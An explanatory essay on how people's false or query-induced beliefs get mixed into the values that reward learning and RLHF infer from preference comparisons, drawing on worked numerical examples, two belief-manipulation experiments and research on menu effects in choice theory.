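# How beliefs and values mix when people answer preference queries, and whether the mixture is noise or a confound

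## What a preference query asks, and why one answer cannot separate belief from value

A preference query asks a person which of two or more options they prefer. Developers of AI systems put very large numbers of these queries to people, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers, pictures or routes than to write down what makes one good. A program uses the picks to estimate a reward function, a numerical stand-in for a person's values that scores anything the AI system might do. The developers then train the system to score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) count it among the main tools for aligning powerful AI systems, which means getting them to do what people want.

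A person's answer to a preference query depends on both what they value and what they believe. Someone who avoids a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous makes the same choice as someone who enjoys a long walk. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, use this case to argue that the reward function a program learns is "a composite of true intent and false beliefs". The program may then act on that composite in places where the false belief never applied.

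Companies still rely on human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks outside workers do to improve its models. Image generation also depends on comparisons, and HPDv3, one of the datasets that *PosterReward* (2026) reviews, contains 1.17 million of them. The labels are expensive. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes them as a key bottleneck and notes that developers often assemble the pairs in batches before anyone labels them. Developers cannot then adapt the next question to what a labeller turns out to believe.

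### From a pick to a reward function

The theory mostly deals with trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions that the person sees as one option, such as a robot's route across a room or a stretch of a chess game. For a language model, a whole reply can be the option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour, even switching a robot off, as a choice from a set of options. Comparing two trajectories is about the simplest case, because the person can see the whole set.

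Write $R(A)$ for the score of trajectory $A$, usually the sum of the rewards at each of its steps. The standard assumption about how people answer is the logit choice model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)]}}$$

The chance of picking $A$ rises smoothly with its lead over $B$, and it is one half when the scores tie. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost never pick the worse option. Psychologists and economists use the same curve. Jeon and colleagues also justify it mathematically. If all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, then the logit model is the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the one that adds the fewest assumptions.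 A wider margin means a smaller $\beta$.

To fit a reward function, the program uses the formula to calculate how probable each recorded pick would be under a candidate reward function, then multiplies those probabilities together. It can search for the candidate with the highest product (maximum likelihood), or keep a weight on every candidate and update the weights after each answer (Bayesian inference). In more recent work, the candidates are usually different settings of a neural network.

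Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot that can cross a rug or go round it. Their candidate reward functions put weights on avoiding the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal. A person sees two routes that both end at the goal and picks the one that goes round. If the person never errs, that answer rules out every candidate that rewards going on the rug. It gives no information about the weight on reaching the goal, because both routes get there. A comparison is informative only about the features that differ between the options, and it is hard to make two options differ in just one feature.

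Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on the picks, without a separate reward function. The same issue still applies to them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* explains that DPO still fits a logistic curve to pairs and that a reward function remains implicit in the result.

The formula has no term for the person's beliefs. When an outcome is uncertain, calculating $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ requires probabilities, and the learning program uses its own. It interprets an answer as if the person knew how the environment really works. Shaheen and colleagues call this the matched-dynamics assumption and say that much of the field makes it without recognising it.

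### Belief, values and preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2023) holds that the preferences economists work with are also total, meaning that they take in everything the person considers relevant to the choice except beliefs and constraints. Preferences among actions then depend on preferences among the possible consequences and beliefs about how likely those consequences are.

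A belief is what a person takes to be true or likely, including what an option contains and what would follow from it. Values are what the person cares about for its own sake, apart from what they take to be true. When someone compares two options, they apply their values to the options as they believe them to be and report the resulting preference. The reported preference can therefore reverse when their beliefs change, even if their values stay the same.

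In Hausman's example, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, is on a diet, or is wearing a suit that the second scoop might drip on. Hausman concludes that preferences could satisfy the economists' axioms only if they were preferences between complete states of the world. A preference query can show only part of such a state, such as two routes on a map or two paragraphs of text, and the person fills in the rest from belief. For example, a worker who compares two replies about the dose of a medicine has to fill in which dose is right.

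Revealed preference theory implies that there is nothing to separate, because it defines preferences as patterns in choice. On this view, a person who picks the long path prefers the long path. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against the view with the case of Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably predict Sam's next choice wrongly. Beck also observes that models of consumer choice usually leave out beliefs because they assume buyers have all the relevant information, which is close to the assumption that Shaheen and colleagues find in reward learning.

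A longer record that included what Sam does after the first mouthful would correct the mistake in Sam's case, as a defender of the theory might point out. But a labeller who picks between two routes on a screen never walks either of them, and so may never make the second, better-informed choice that would expose a mistake.

### The cliff path

The problem is easiest to see in a numerical example. The one below resembles the cliff-side grid in which Shaheen and colleagues ran their games, but it is much simpler.

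A walker can follow a path along a cliff or an inland path that takes 10 minutes longer. A fall from the cliff path has probability $p$, and the walker considers a fall as bad as losing $C$ minutes. The expected loss from taking the cliff path is therefore $pC$ minutes, and the walker takes the inland path when $pC$ exceeds 10.

Suppose $C$ is 100 minutes and the walker believes that $p$ is 0.2. The expected loss, $pC$, is then 20 minutes, which is more than the 10 minutes the cliff path saves, so the walker takes the long path. In fact $p$ is only 0.02. Had the walker known this, the expected loss would have been 2 minutes, and the walker would have taken the cliff path.

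Suppose a program, the learner, tries to infer $C$ from the walker's choice. It is given the correct value of $p$, 0.02, and assumes that the walker knows it too. Since the walker takes the long path, the learner calculates that $0.02 \times C$ must be more than 10, so $C$ must exceed 500. The true figure is 100. The error comes entirely from the assumption that the walker knew $p$.

The number $C$ belongs to the walker's values and $p$ to their beliefs, but the choice depends only on the product. Very different people can share a product:

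| Walker | $C$ | Believed $p$ | $pC$ | Choice | Choice if they knew that $p$ is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | long path | cliff path |
| Cautious and well informed | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | long path | long path |
| Bold and badly misinformed | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | long path | cliff path |

More questions about the same cliff would not help a learner tell these walkers apart. The learner could vary the number of minutes saved until it finds the point at which the walker switches, which is 20 for all of them. That gives the exact value of $pC$ but doesn't help separate $p$ from $C$. A learner that assumes $p$ is 0.02 will divide 20 by 0.02 and estimate $C$ at 1,000, and the extra data will have made that estimate more precise but no more accurate.

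Although the logit model allows for mistakes, a learner that holds $p$ at 0.02 cannot explain a steady majority for the long path as carelessness. If $\beta$ is 0.2 per minute, the misinformed walker picks the long path about 88% of the time, while a walker with the same values and the true belief picks it about 17% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ moves both figures towards 50%, but never raises the second above 50%, so the learner has to raise $C$ to account for the majority. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) made the general point early on in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. People depart from ideal choice in systematic ways, including through persistent false beliefs, and a program that treats these departures as random error risks drawing mistaken conclusions about what people want.

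An AI system that has learned a $C$ of 1,000 will recommend the long path, which is the path the walker took, but it can go wrong when it uses the same reward function elsewhere. Suppose it next plans a route on which a footbridge would save 15 minutes. The chance of a fall is again 0.02, and the walker knows it. The walker would cross, because the expected loss from a fall is 2 minutes. The system calculates an expected loss of 20 minutes, so it avoids the bridge.

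The opposite mistake is more worrying. A walker with the same $C$ of 100 who thinks the cliff is almost perfectly safe, with a $p$ of 0.002, chooses as if $pC$ were 0.2. Given enough answers, the learner infers a $C$ of 10. It will then accept a one-in-ten chance of a fall to save 5 minutes, which the walker would refuse if they understood the risk.

The example simplifies at least one thing by treating $C$, the badness of a fall, as purely a value. How bad a fall is depends on how far down the ground is, and the walker has beliefs about that too. Even a learner that recovered $C$ would still have to separate belief from value within it.

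A labeller's answer can also depend on what they believe about the system being trained. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for a car that can follow it faultlessly and drive well afterwards. If the labeller picks the short road because they believe the trained car will be that good, and they are wrong, the training may produce a car that drives off the edge. Here $p$ is a fact about a system that nobody has finished training, so the labeller cannot look it up, and the developers may not know it either.

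### Taking the belief back out

Belief-correction is any method that tries to learn a person's values without distortion from their false beliefs. In the cliff path example, if the learner finds out that the walker believed $p$ was 0.2, it can divide 20 by 0.2 to recover the true $C$ of 100. It can then plan with the true probability and recommend the cliff path, as the walker would want if they knew the facts.

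Evans and colleagues' program infers beliefs and values together. In one of their cases, a diner takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. A nearby noodle shop is closed, and the diner may or may not know this. If the diner was confident that the shop was open, the route makes most sense for someone who badly wanted noodles. If not, the route is no evidence either way about whether the diner wanted noodles. The diner might also have gone the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. When 40 people were asked to explain the same walk, false beliefs and plain preferences did better as explanations than resistance to temptation. One participant wrote that the diner had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. People seem to allow for each other's beliefs in this way without being told to.

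Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, applied the idea to comparisons. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One trajectory takes a single step to the left edge of a grid, the other takes two steps, and neither reaches the treasure. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end would sensibly pick the second, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would pick the first. If only the rewards within the trajectories counted, the first would be better whatever anyone believed about the grid, because its total is −1 and the second's is −2.

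Suppose that the grid does not wrap around but the person thinks it does. A learner that scores each move by its merits on the true grid, and assumes that the person does the same, can explain the pick only by placing a large reward at the left edge, so it misreads a false belief as a desire. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding a continuation value, $V$, to the rewards of each trajectory and estimating it alongside the reward function. $V$ represents how good the person expects things to be after the trajectory ends, so it can account for the mistaken belief. Similarly, a chess player who keeps choosing lines that win the opponent's queen may care only about winning the game, in which case the queen's appeal belongs in $V$. How well this method can separate belief from value depends on what one assumes about the person, since choices alone are often consistent with several combinations of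 the two.

Marklund and Van Roy's method, like many others, learns about people's beliefs from their answers to preference queries. This is reasonably safe if people already hold those beliefs and being asked doesn't change them, but there are reasons to doubt that. Shaheen and colleagues warn that a participant's picture of the environment may change during a study, and Dandekar and colleagues cite older psychology research on preferences that people form while stating them.

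A walker might think, on an ordinary day, that a cliff path carries a risk of 0.02, and a researcher might record that figure. Later, the walker sees the cliff path and another route side by side, pictures the drop, and answers as if the risk were 0.2. The learner corrects with the recorded belief, divides 20 by 0.02, and gets a $C$ of 1,000, the same value it would have reached without the correction. If comparing options itself makes people form beliefs, do their answers bring back the distortion that belief-correction was meant to remove?

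## Experiments that change people's beliefs and watch their preferences move

Whether comparing options creates beliefs matters only if beliefs move people's answers in the first place. In the cliff path example they do so by construction. To find out whether real people behave like the walker, an experimenter has to change what participants believe about the options while leaving alone what they care about, and then see whether their choices change. Two teams have tried this. One changed beliefs about the ground underfoot, and the other changed beliefs about how well an agent drives. (An agent here is whatever carries out the chosen option, such as a robot, a car or a character in a game.)

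### An elf, a cookie and some cliffs

Shaheen and colleagues recruited 211 people, most of them students at Arizona State University, to help a character called Elfie plan a walk to a cookie. Each map was a 6-by-12 grid of tiles with 12 to 25 holes, which stood for drops off a cliff. Everyone had the same goal of getting Elfie to the cookie without a fall.

For every map, the researchers calculated ideal routes with two planners that differ only in their assumptions about the ground. In the first, the ground is stable, so a route can pass right beside a hole at no risk. In the second, a tile next to a hole has a one-in-three chance of sliding Elfie in, so routes keep their distance. Both planners use the same reward function, which gives −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a fall. The researchers chose maps on which the two planners' routes would be far apart.

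Each participant saw pictures of dry grass and of ice, then played on one of the two, chosen at random. They rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip when following a plan that ran along the cliff edge and one that stayed away from it. They also drew some routes of their own. These early ratings and routes served as a baseline.

The researchers then announced that they had received more information. By a second random draw, some participants read that the ground was stable and cliff edges were "completely safe". The others read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone rated the chance of slipping again and went on to three games, in random order:

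- In the comparison game, which is an ordinary preference query, they picked one of two routes across the same map. One route came from each planner, with some random variation.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which forced Elfie to plan again from that point.

Each game had five scored rounds. Nobody saw Elfie walk a route, so nobody could learn from the results whether the ground was really slippery.

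To put the three games on one scale, the researchers measured how far each participant's routes lay from those of the two planners:

$$Y = \frac{d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}$$

Here $d_{\text{stable}}$ and $d_{\text{slippery}}$ are the average distances from the stable-ground planner's routes and the slippery-ground planner's routes, respectively. The constant 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that hugs the edge of the map. Someone whose routes lie 100 from the stable planner's and 20 from the slippery planner's gets 102.5, and someone with the reverse pattern gets 22.5. $Y$ therefore works as a caution score. The researchers standardised it, so the results below are in standard deviations.

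### How much of the effect passed through belief

The text might change people's routes by changing what they believe about the ground, or in some other way. Mediation analysis is a statistical method for dividing an effect between a suspected route and everything else. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, call the part that passes through the suspected go-between, or mediator, the indirect effect. The rest is the direct effect. In its simplest form the method fits two equations:

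$$M = aX + \text{controls}, \qquad Y = bM + c'X + \text{controls}$$

In Elfie's case, $X$ is the text (0 for slippery, 1 for stable), $M$ is the second rating of how likely a slip is beside the cliff, and $Y$ is the caution score. The controls include the baseline measures. The coefficient $a$ is the text's effect on the rating, and $b$ is the difference in caution that goes with a higher rating among people who read the same text. The indirect effect is their product, $ab$, and the direct effect is $c'$. In linear models like these, the direct and indirect effects add up to the text's total effect.

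Shaheen and colleagues ran the analysis separately for the two sets of pictures:

| Pictures | $a$ | $b$ | Indirect effect, $ab$ | 95% interval for $ab$ | Direct effect, $c'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grass | −1.326 | 0.448 | −0.593 | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.475 |
| Ice and snow | −0.918 | 0.356 | −0.327 | −0.547 to −0.149 | −0.662 |

With the grass pictures, people who read that the ground was stable rated a slip 1.326 standard deviations less likely than people who read that it was slippery. Each standard deviation increase in the rating went with a 0.448 standard deviation increase in caution, so the reassuring text lowered caution by 0.593 standard deviations through the rating. Both intervals exclude zero. The indirect effect looks smaller with the ice pictures, but the interval for the difference between the two settings runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so the data are compatible with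 no difference.

The direct and indirect effects add up to about 1.07 standard deviations with grass and 0.99 with ice. This total is the best-supported number in the experiment because the texts were assigned at random, so people who dreaded falls or were in a hurry to reach the cookie were equally likely to be in either group. A learner that ignored beliefs would have to attribute different values to the two groups, even though random assignment had made them alike on average.

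The gap of one standard deviation is closer to the effect beliefs can have under favourable conditions than to their effect in a typical dataset. The researchers built the options from two planners that differ only in their beliefs about the ground, used maps that keep the planners' routes apart, and call the contrast between the two texts drastic. In an ordinary preference query, the options differ in many ways at once, and the labeller's misconception may be slight.

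The estimates of the direct and indirect effects are less certain than the estimate of the total effect, because participants were randomly assigned a text but not a belief. Among people who read the same text, those who rated the cliff edge as more dangerous may also have differed in other ways. Suppose some participants minded the thought of Elfie falling more than others. They might rate the edge as more dangerous and also choose wider routes, but the wider routes would come from their values. This would inflate $b$, and the analysis would attribute some of the effect of values to beliefs. The baseline ratings and routes should remove part of this problem, since participants who strongly minded falls would have drawn wide routes from the start, but they cannot remove all of it. Schuler and colleagues explain that randomising the cause does not randomise the mediator, and that no test on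 the data can rule out an unmeasured influence on both mediator and outcome. A researcher can calculate how strong such an influence would have to be to overturn the result, but Shaheen and colleagues do not report that calculation.

The researchers checked whether the pattern depended on the kind of feedback. They found no detectable difference between comparisons, corrections and interventions in either the link from rating to caution or the direct effect of the text. The smallest p-value in any of these tests was 0.428 with grass and 0.120 with ice. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.) They conclude that belief affects all three kinds of feedback consistently. But each setting had only about half of the 211 participants, so the tests could have missed a real difference of modest size, and the figures in the table pool the three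 games. The results still support the researchers' practical point that a developer who replaces comparisons with corrections should not expect the problem to go away.

### What the slip rating did not capture

When the analysis controls for the rating, the text still shifts caution by 0.475 standard deviations with grass and 0.662 with ice. With ice, this remaining effect is about twice the effect that passed through measured belief. If the remaining effects came entirely from something other than belief, the experiment would be much weaker evidence that a choice depends on $pC$.

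Much of the direct effect may be belief that the rating didn't capture. The measure was a single question with five possible answers about a single plan, while a route across the map depends on what a person expects at every tile near a hole. Schuler and colleagues explain that measuring a mediator badly shrinks the indirect effect and increases the direct effect by the same amount. In their example, a scale has a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. In a linear analysis, the indirect effect then comes out about 20% too small. By the same arithmetic, the whole direct effect with grass would vanish if the slip rating had a reliability of about 0.56. With ice, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.33. A reliability of 0.56 seems plausible for one five-point question, but 0.33 would be very low, so something besides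 unmeasured belief probably contributed to the direct effect with ice.

Participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues anticipated this and wrote the texts to describe the ground without advising which path to take. But both texts open with commands ("BE CAREFUL!" in the slippery version and "Relax" in the stable one), which a participant could obey without forming any view about how often tiles slip. "Be careful" could also make a fall matter more to someone, which would change $C$ rather than $p$.

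Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,252 participants what the researchers expected them to do. The participants' guesses about the hypothesis changed, but their behaviour did not detectably change, and the results suggest that such demand effects are usually below 0.2 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, which drew mostly on students who took part in person, estimated 0.21 (interval 0.12 to 0.30). Shaheen and colleagues' participants were mostly students playing online, so they fall between these two groups. Even an effect of 0.30 is less than a third of the total shift in caution.

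This comparison is reassuring only if the texts worked like a hint about the hypothesis, and they may have been closer to a request. Woodley and colleagues also review experiments in which researchers told participants outright that acting in a certain way would do the researchers a favour. This moved behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations in one set of economic games, but another team used the same wording in other tasks and found small, inconsistent effects. So compliance could plausibly explain some of the leftover effect, but it is hard to say how much.

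The slip rating may also have influenced the participants. They answered it just before the games, and it drew their attention to slipping at the cliff edge, which is exactly what separates the two planners. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, warn that a question placed between a treatment and its outcome can itself strengthen or undo the treatment's effect. They cite research in which the ease of recalling something affected later judgements only when participants had first rated how easy the recall was. If the slip rating had a similar influence, some people used the information about the ground because the question had just drawn their attention to it. Everyone in the study answered the rating, so its influence can't be estimated from these data. Hauser and colleagues suggest running the same experiment without the question to see whether the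 treatment has the same effect.

*How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (Han and Lee, 2024) gives another reason not to read much into the exact split. In its simulated experiments, the mediator measures the state that the treatment is meant to change, as the slip rating does. A true effect existed in every simulated condition, yet the analysis found an indirect effect anywhere from almost never to every time. This happened partly because a successful treatment and an accurate measure of it carry nearly the same information, so the analysis cannot separate their effects. That was probably not a serious problem here, because the coefficients in the table imply a correlation between text and rating of roughly 0.66 with grass and 0.46 with ice, well below 1.

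But Han and Lee also point out that a middling correlation can arise in two ways. The text may have given everyone in a group nearly the same belief, which the rating measured badly, or it may have left people with different beliefs, which the rating measured well. In the first case, differences in the ratings would be mostly error and should predict little about people's routes. In fact, the ratings did predict routes among people who had read the same text. This suggests that real differences in belief remained and mattered, although the worry about people who just mind falls more still applies.

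### Beliefs about who is driving

The example of the car on the cliff road depends on the labeller's belief about the system in training, rather than on a fact about the world, like the stable or slippery ground. Dandekar and colleagues tested beliefs about the system in a driving study, alongside a mathematical bound and simulations of the harm such beliefs can do. Before the comparisons, one group of participants watched videos of good driving, another watched videos of bad driving, and a third had no such priming. The study used 15 pairs of options. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs and had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rate the replies.

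If people judge an option partly by what they expect the agent to manage, the groups should answer differently even when they see the same pairs. They did, though the evidence is modest. A test across all three groups gave a p-value of 0.033, and a comparison of people who had watched good driving with those who had watched bad driving gave 0.015. Multiplying the second value by three, a blunt correction for the three possible pairings of groups, gives 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

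The two primed groups differed by a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group is 31 percentage points more likely to score higher than to score lower (about 65.5% against 34.5% if there are no ties). The groups overlap heavily, but a short set of videos had a visible effect on how people compared the options.

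Neither primed group differed significantly from the unprimed group, possibly because the groups were too small. If unprimed people expect middling driving, each set of videos would move answers only about half as far from theirs as the primed groups are from each other. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people, and each group had 46. Without a clear difference from the unprimed group, we can't tell whether the good driving raised expectations, the bad driving lowered them, or both. Developers also can't learn from this experiment whether ordinary labellers, who have watched no videos, expect too much or too little of an agent.

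As with "BE CAREFUL!", the priming may have affected values too. Someone who has just watched bad driving may think this agent is likely to crash, or may have been reminded how unpleasant a crash is. Either would make them favour the safer option. The questions about belief can show whether the videos changed what people expected of the agent, but not that this was the only change.

### Keeping only the confident answers

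Dandekar and colleagues began with 259 people and ended with 138, or 46 in each group, after attention checks and other filtering. They also kept only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Keeping only these answers is defensible because a person who hardly cares which option wins chooses almost at random, and many such answers can hide a real effect in noise.

Confidence comes after the videos, which may have changed it. Schuler and colleagues call a variable with two causes a collider, and they warn that selecting people or data by a collider can distort the relationship between its causes. Confidence might well be a collider, since it could depend both on which videos a person watched and on which option they favour.

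As a hypothetical example, suppose the videos change nobody's choice, and each primed group gives 50 answers favouring a short, risky road and 50 favouring a long, safe one. But watching good driving makes people surer when they pick the short road, and watching bad driving makes them surer when they pick the long one. In the good-driving group, 40 short-road answers and 20 long-road answers pass the confidence filter. In the bad-driving group, the numbers are reversed. The filtered data then show 67% for the short road in the good-driving group and 33% in the bad-driving group, although the full data show no difference.

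In this scenario, beliefs about the agent would still have changed how sure people felt, but a learner that received all the picks and no confidence ratings, as is standard, would be unaffected. Nothing suggests that the actual results arose this way. More probably, the videos changed both choices and confidence, in which case the filter exaggerates the effect that a developer would see in unfiltered data. The simplest check would be to compare the groups on all their answers, with confidence as a second outcome. A larger study that committed to this analysis in advance would be more informative than any argument about the filter.

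The evidence on beliefs about the world is much stronger than the evidence on beliefs about the agent. The text about the ground produced a large shift under random assignment, and compliance is unlikely to explain all of it. The driving videos produced a smaller shift that depends more on the researchers' choices about which data to keep. Still, the two results point the same way, and there was little reason to expect people to ignore what they had just learned about the ground or the driver, so it seems safe to accept that the beliefs people bring to a preference query affect how they answer it.

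### Why neither experiment catches beliefs that the comparison creates

In both experiments the researchers supplied the belief first and asked for comparisons afterwards. That order suits their question, but it hides any belief that arises from the comparison itself. Suppose that seeing two routes side by side makes everyone think the cliff edge is more dangerous than they did before. The people who read that the ground was stable and the people who read that it was slippery all become more cautious. If both groups shift by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, and both analyses measure only that difference.

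Detecting such a belief would require a different experiment, one that randomly assigns people to compare the options either before or after they state what they believe. Half the participants might rate the risk of slipping and then see the pair of routes, while the other half see the pair first. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would have to come from the comparison.

Shaheen and colleagues' public data might already contain some evidence of whether comparing routes changes what people believe about the ground. The games came in random order, so some people corrected Elfie's routes before making any comparisons and others did so afterwards. If comparing routes changes beliefs, the two sets of corrections should differ. The researchers tested only whether it mattered if a game came first, second or third. With the ice pictures, people were 0.168 standard deviations more cautious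 in their first game than in their third, and with grass the order made no detectable difference. Tiredness, practice or a change in belief could explain a drift that small. The researchers didn't measure any change in belief during the games, because they collected the last slip rating before the first game.

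## Beliefs people draw from the question itself

Shaheen and colleagues explicitly told their participants about the ground before they compared two routes. An ordinary preference query comes without such a briefing, yet people still learn things from it, or think they do. They fill in details that the descriptions leave out, draw conclusions from the options on offer and the wording of the question, and guess what the asker will do with the answer. Beliefs formed in these ways are query-induced beliefs, which people did not hold before the question and form because of it.

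### Frog's legs on the menu

The best-known example comes from *Games and Decisions* (1957), a textbook by Luce and Raiffa. A man walks into a modest restaurant in a strange city, and the waiter offers him salmon or steak. He would have steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he isn't sure about this one, so he orders salmon. The waiter then returns to say that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The man detests both but changes his order to steak.

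Some illustrative numbers, which are not Luce and Raiffa's, show how this can be sensible. Suppose steak is worth 10 to the diner in a good restaurant and 0 in a bad one, while salmon is worth 6 in either. At even odds that the restaurant is good, steak is worth 5 on average, so the diner takes salmon. Now suppose that 60% of good restaurants offer frog's legs and only 10% of bad ones do. Once the diner learns that frog's legs are available, Bayes' rule gives

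$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{frog's legs}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.30}{0.35} \approx 0.86$$

Steak is now worth about 8.6 on average, more than salmon. The diner's belief about the kitchen has changed, but their values haven't. A smaller change in belief would have been enough, since steak is the better choice once the chance of a good restaurant passes 60%. Starting from even odds, any dish more than one and a half times as common in good restaurants as in bad ones would raise the chance past that point. A full menu without frog's legs would lower it to about 31%.

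Suppose a learner knows the value of the salmon and of a bad steak, but assumes that the diner always puts the chance of a good restaurant at one half. It concludes from the first order that a good steak is worth less than 12, and from the second that it is worth more than 12. A learner that saw both orders would detect the contradiction, but one that saw only orders from menus with frog's legs would estimate the value at more than 12, when it is actually 10.

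Theories of rational choice usually rule out the diner's switch. Under a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option that nobody wants should not change how a person ranks the others. Luce and Raiffa used the story to show that this principle assumes a new option gives no information about the state of the world.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the point in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) with the example of a person invited to tea by a distant acquaintance. The person would accept, but would rather go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The longer menu of options changes the person's view of the host, and so their expectation of what tea there would be like. Sen called this the epistemic value of the menu.

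Sen also described a reversal that has nothing to do with belief. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but leaves the last one, because the guest prefers not to be the person who takes it. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. A learner has the same difficulty. In both the tea and apple examples, an extra option reverses a choice between the original two, but the learner should attribute the tea reversal to belief and the apple reversal to values.

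### How much of a menu effect is inference?

Real shoppers' choices depend on which options are offered. Simonson and Tversky noted that a brand's market share can rise when a new brand appears. The most relevant effect here is the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the range.

Inference could explain this. Someone buying a first tent may know that they camp about as seriously as most people do, but have no idea what a decent tent costs. If a shop offers tents at \$100 and \$200, they can't tell which is the ordinary one. If the shop also has a tent at \$400, the \$200 tent looks like the one for ordinary campers, so they buy it.

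Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured how much of the effect comes from such inference. They compared choices across different sets of options, as studies of these effects usually do, but also asked participants where they thought the available products lay on a line from low price and low quality to high price and high quality. From these answers they calculated how much choices would shift if inference were the only cause, and compared that with the actual shift. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation in its size across kinds of product.

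This is good evidence that inference matters, but the two-thirds figure applies to the products Prelec and colleagues chose. It also assumes that people placed the products by judgement alone, but their beliefs may be biased towards an option they already favour.

Menu effects must have other causes as well. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found the same kinds of effect when people judged which of several rectangles had the largest area. All the relevant facts were on the screen, so people had no market to draw conclusions about. A learner that treated every menu effect as a change in belief would therefore overcorrect.

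*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) presents a formal model in which rational buyers show both the compromise effect and choice overload, the finding that people sometimes buy less when a shop offers them more options. In the model, some buyers know less than others about which goods would suit them, and firms choose their product lines with demand in mind. The range on the shelf is therefore evidence about what people want, and a poorly informed buyer benefits from using it.

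A simplified example shows how choice overload can follow. Suppose a shop can stock five jams, which 60%, 50%, 20%, 15% and 5% of customers would enjoy, and it stocks the most popular first. A newcomer can't tell from the labels which jams are popular, and will buy only if a jam picked at random has at least a 40% chance of pleasing them. With two jams on the shelf that chance is 55%, so they buy. With all five it is 30%, so they leave with nothing, even though they like jam just as much as before.

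### A pair is also a menu

A preference query usually has only two options, with no third option like the frog's legs, but each option can still affect what a person believes about the other. Sher and McKenzie (2014) showed this in *Options as Information*, with two applicants for a programming job that uses an unfamiliar language. Candidate A had written 10 programs in the language and had better university grades than Candidate B, who had written 70.

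People who saw only one candidate offered A the higher salary, while people who saw both offered more to B. Someone who sees B alone has little idea whether 70 programs is a lot, but it looks like a lot next to A's 10. Psychologists had generally treated the reversal as a mistake, but this difference in information could explain it.

To test whether this inference was enough to produce the reversal, Sher and McKenzie asked the people who had seen A, B or both how much experience they thought applicants typically had. The three groups gave very different estimates. The researchers then gave these estimates as background information to new participants, who each judged a single candidate. The salaries they proposed showed the same reversal, although none of them had compared candidates.

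This design avoids much of the problem with the slip rating in the Elfie study, because the researchers gave one person's belief to another person, whose values had not shaped it.

Something similar could easily happen when people compare replies from a language model. A reply with two worked examples may seem to have plenty beside a reply with none, but too few beside a reply with six. If labellers don't know how many examples such questions need, they may use the other reply as their standard. The score a learner gives to the two examples will then depend partly on which replies the developer happened to pair.

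Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Controlling for Compromise Effects Debiases Estimates of Preference Parameters*, found that the options offered can distort a measurement of values. Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a price list, a series of choices between gambles and other payments that become steadily more or less attractive. Where a person switches indicates how much risk they will accept. Beauchamp and colleagues gave such lists to 550 people and varied which choices came in the middle, and the estimated attitudes to risk moved with them. The experiment doesn't establish that inferences from the list caused the shift, and some participants may just have been drawn to the middle. Either way, an economist who used only one version of the list would not see the distortion.

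### Filling in what the description leaves out

People also guess missing facts about an option from what they know about it. *Jack of All Trades or Master of One* (2006), a paper on consumer choice, gives the examples of buyers who take a higher price as a sign of higher quality and expect a more reliable product to have a longer warranty.

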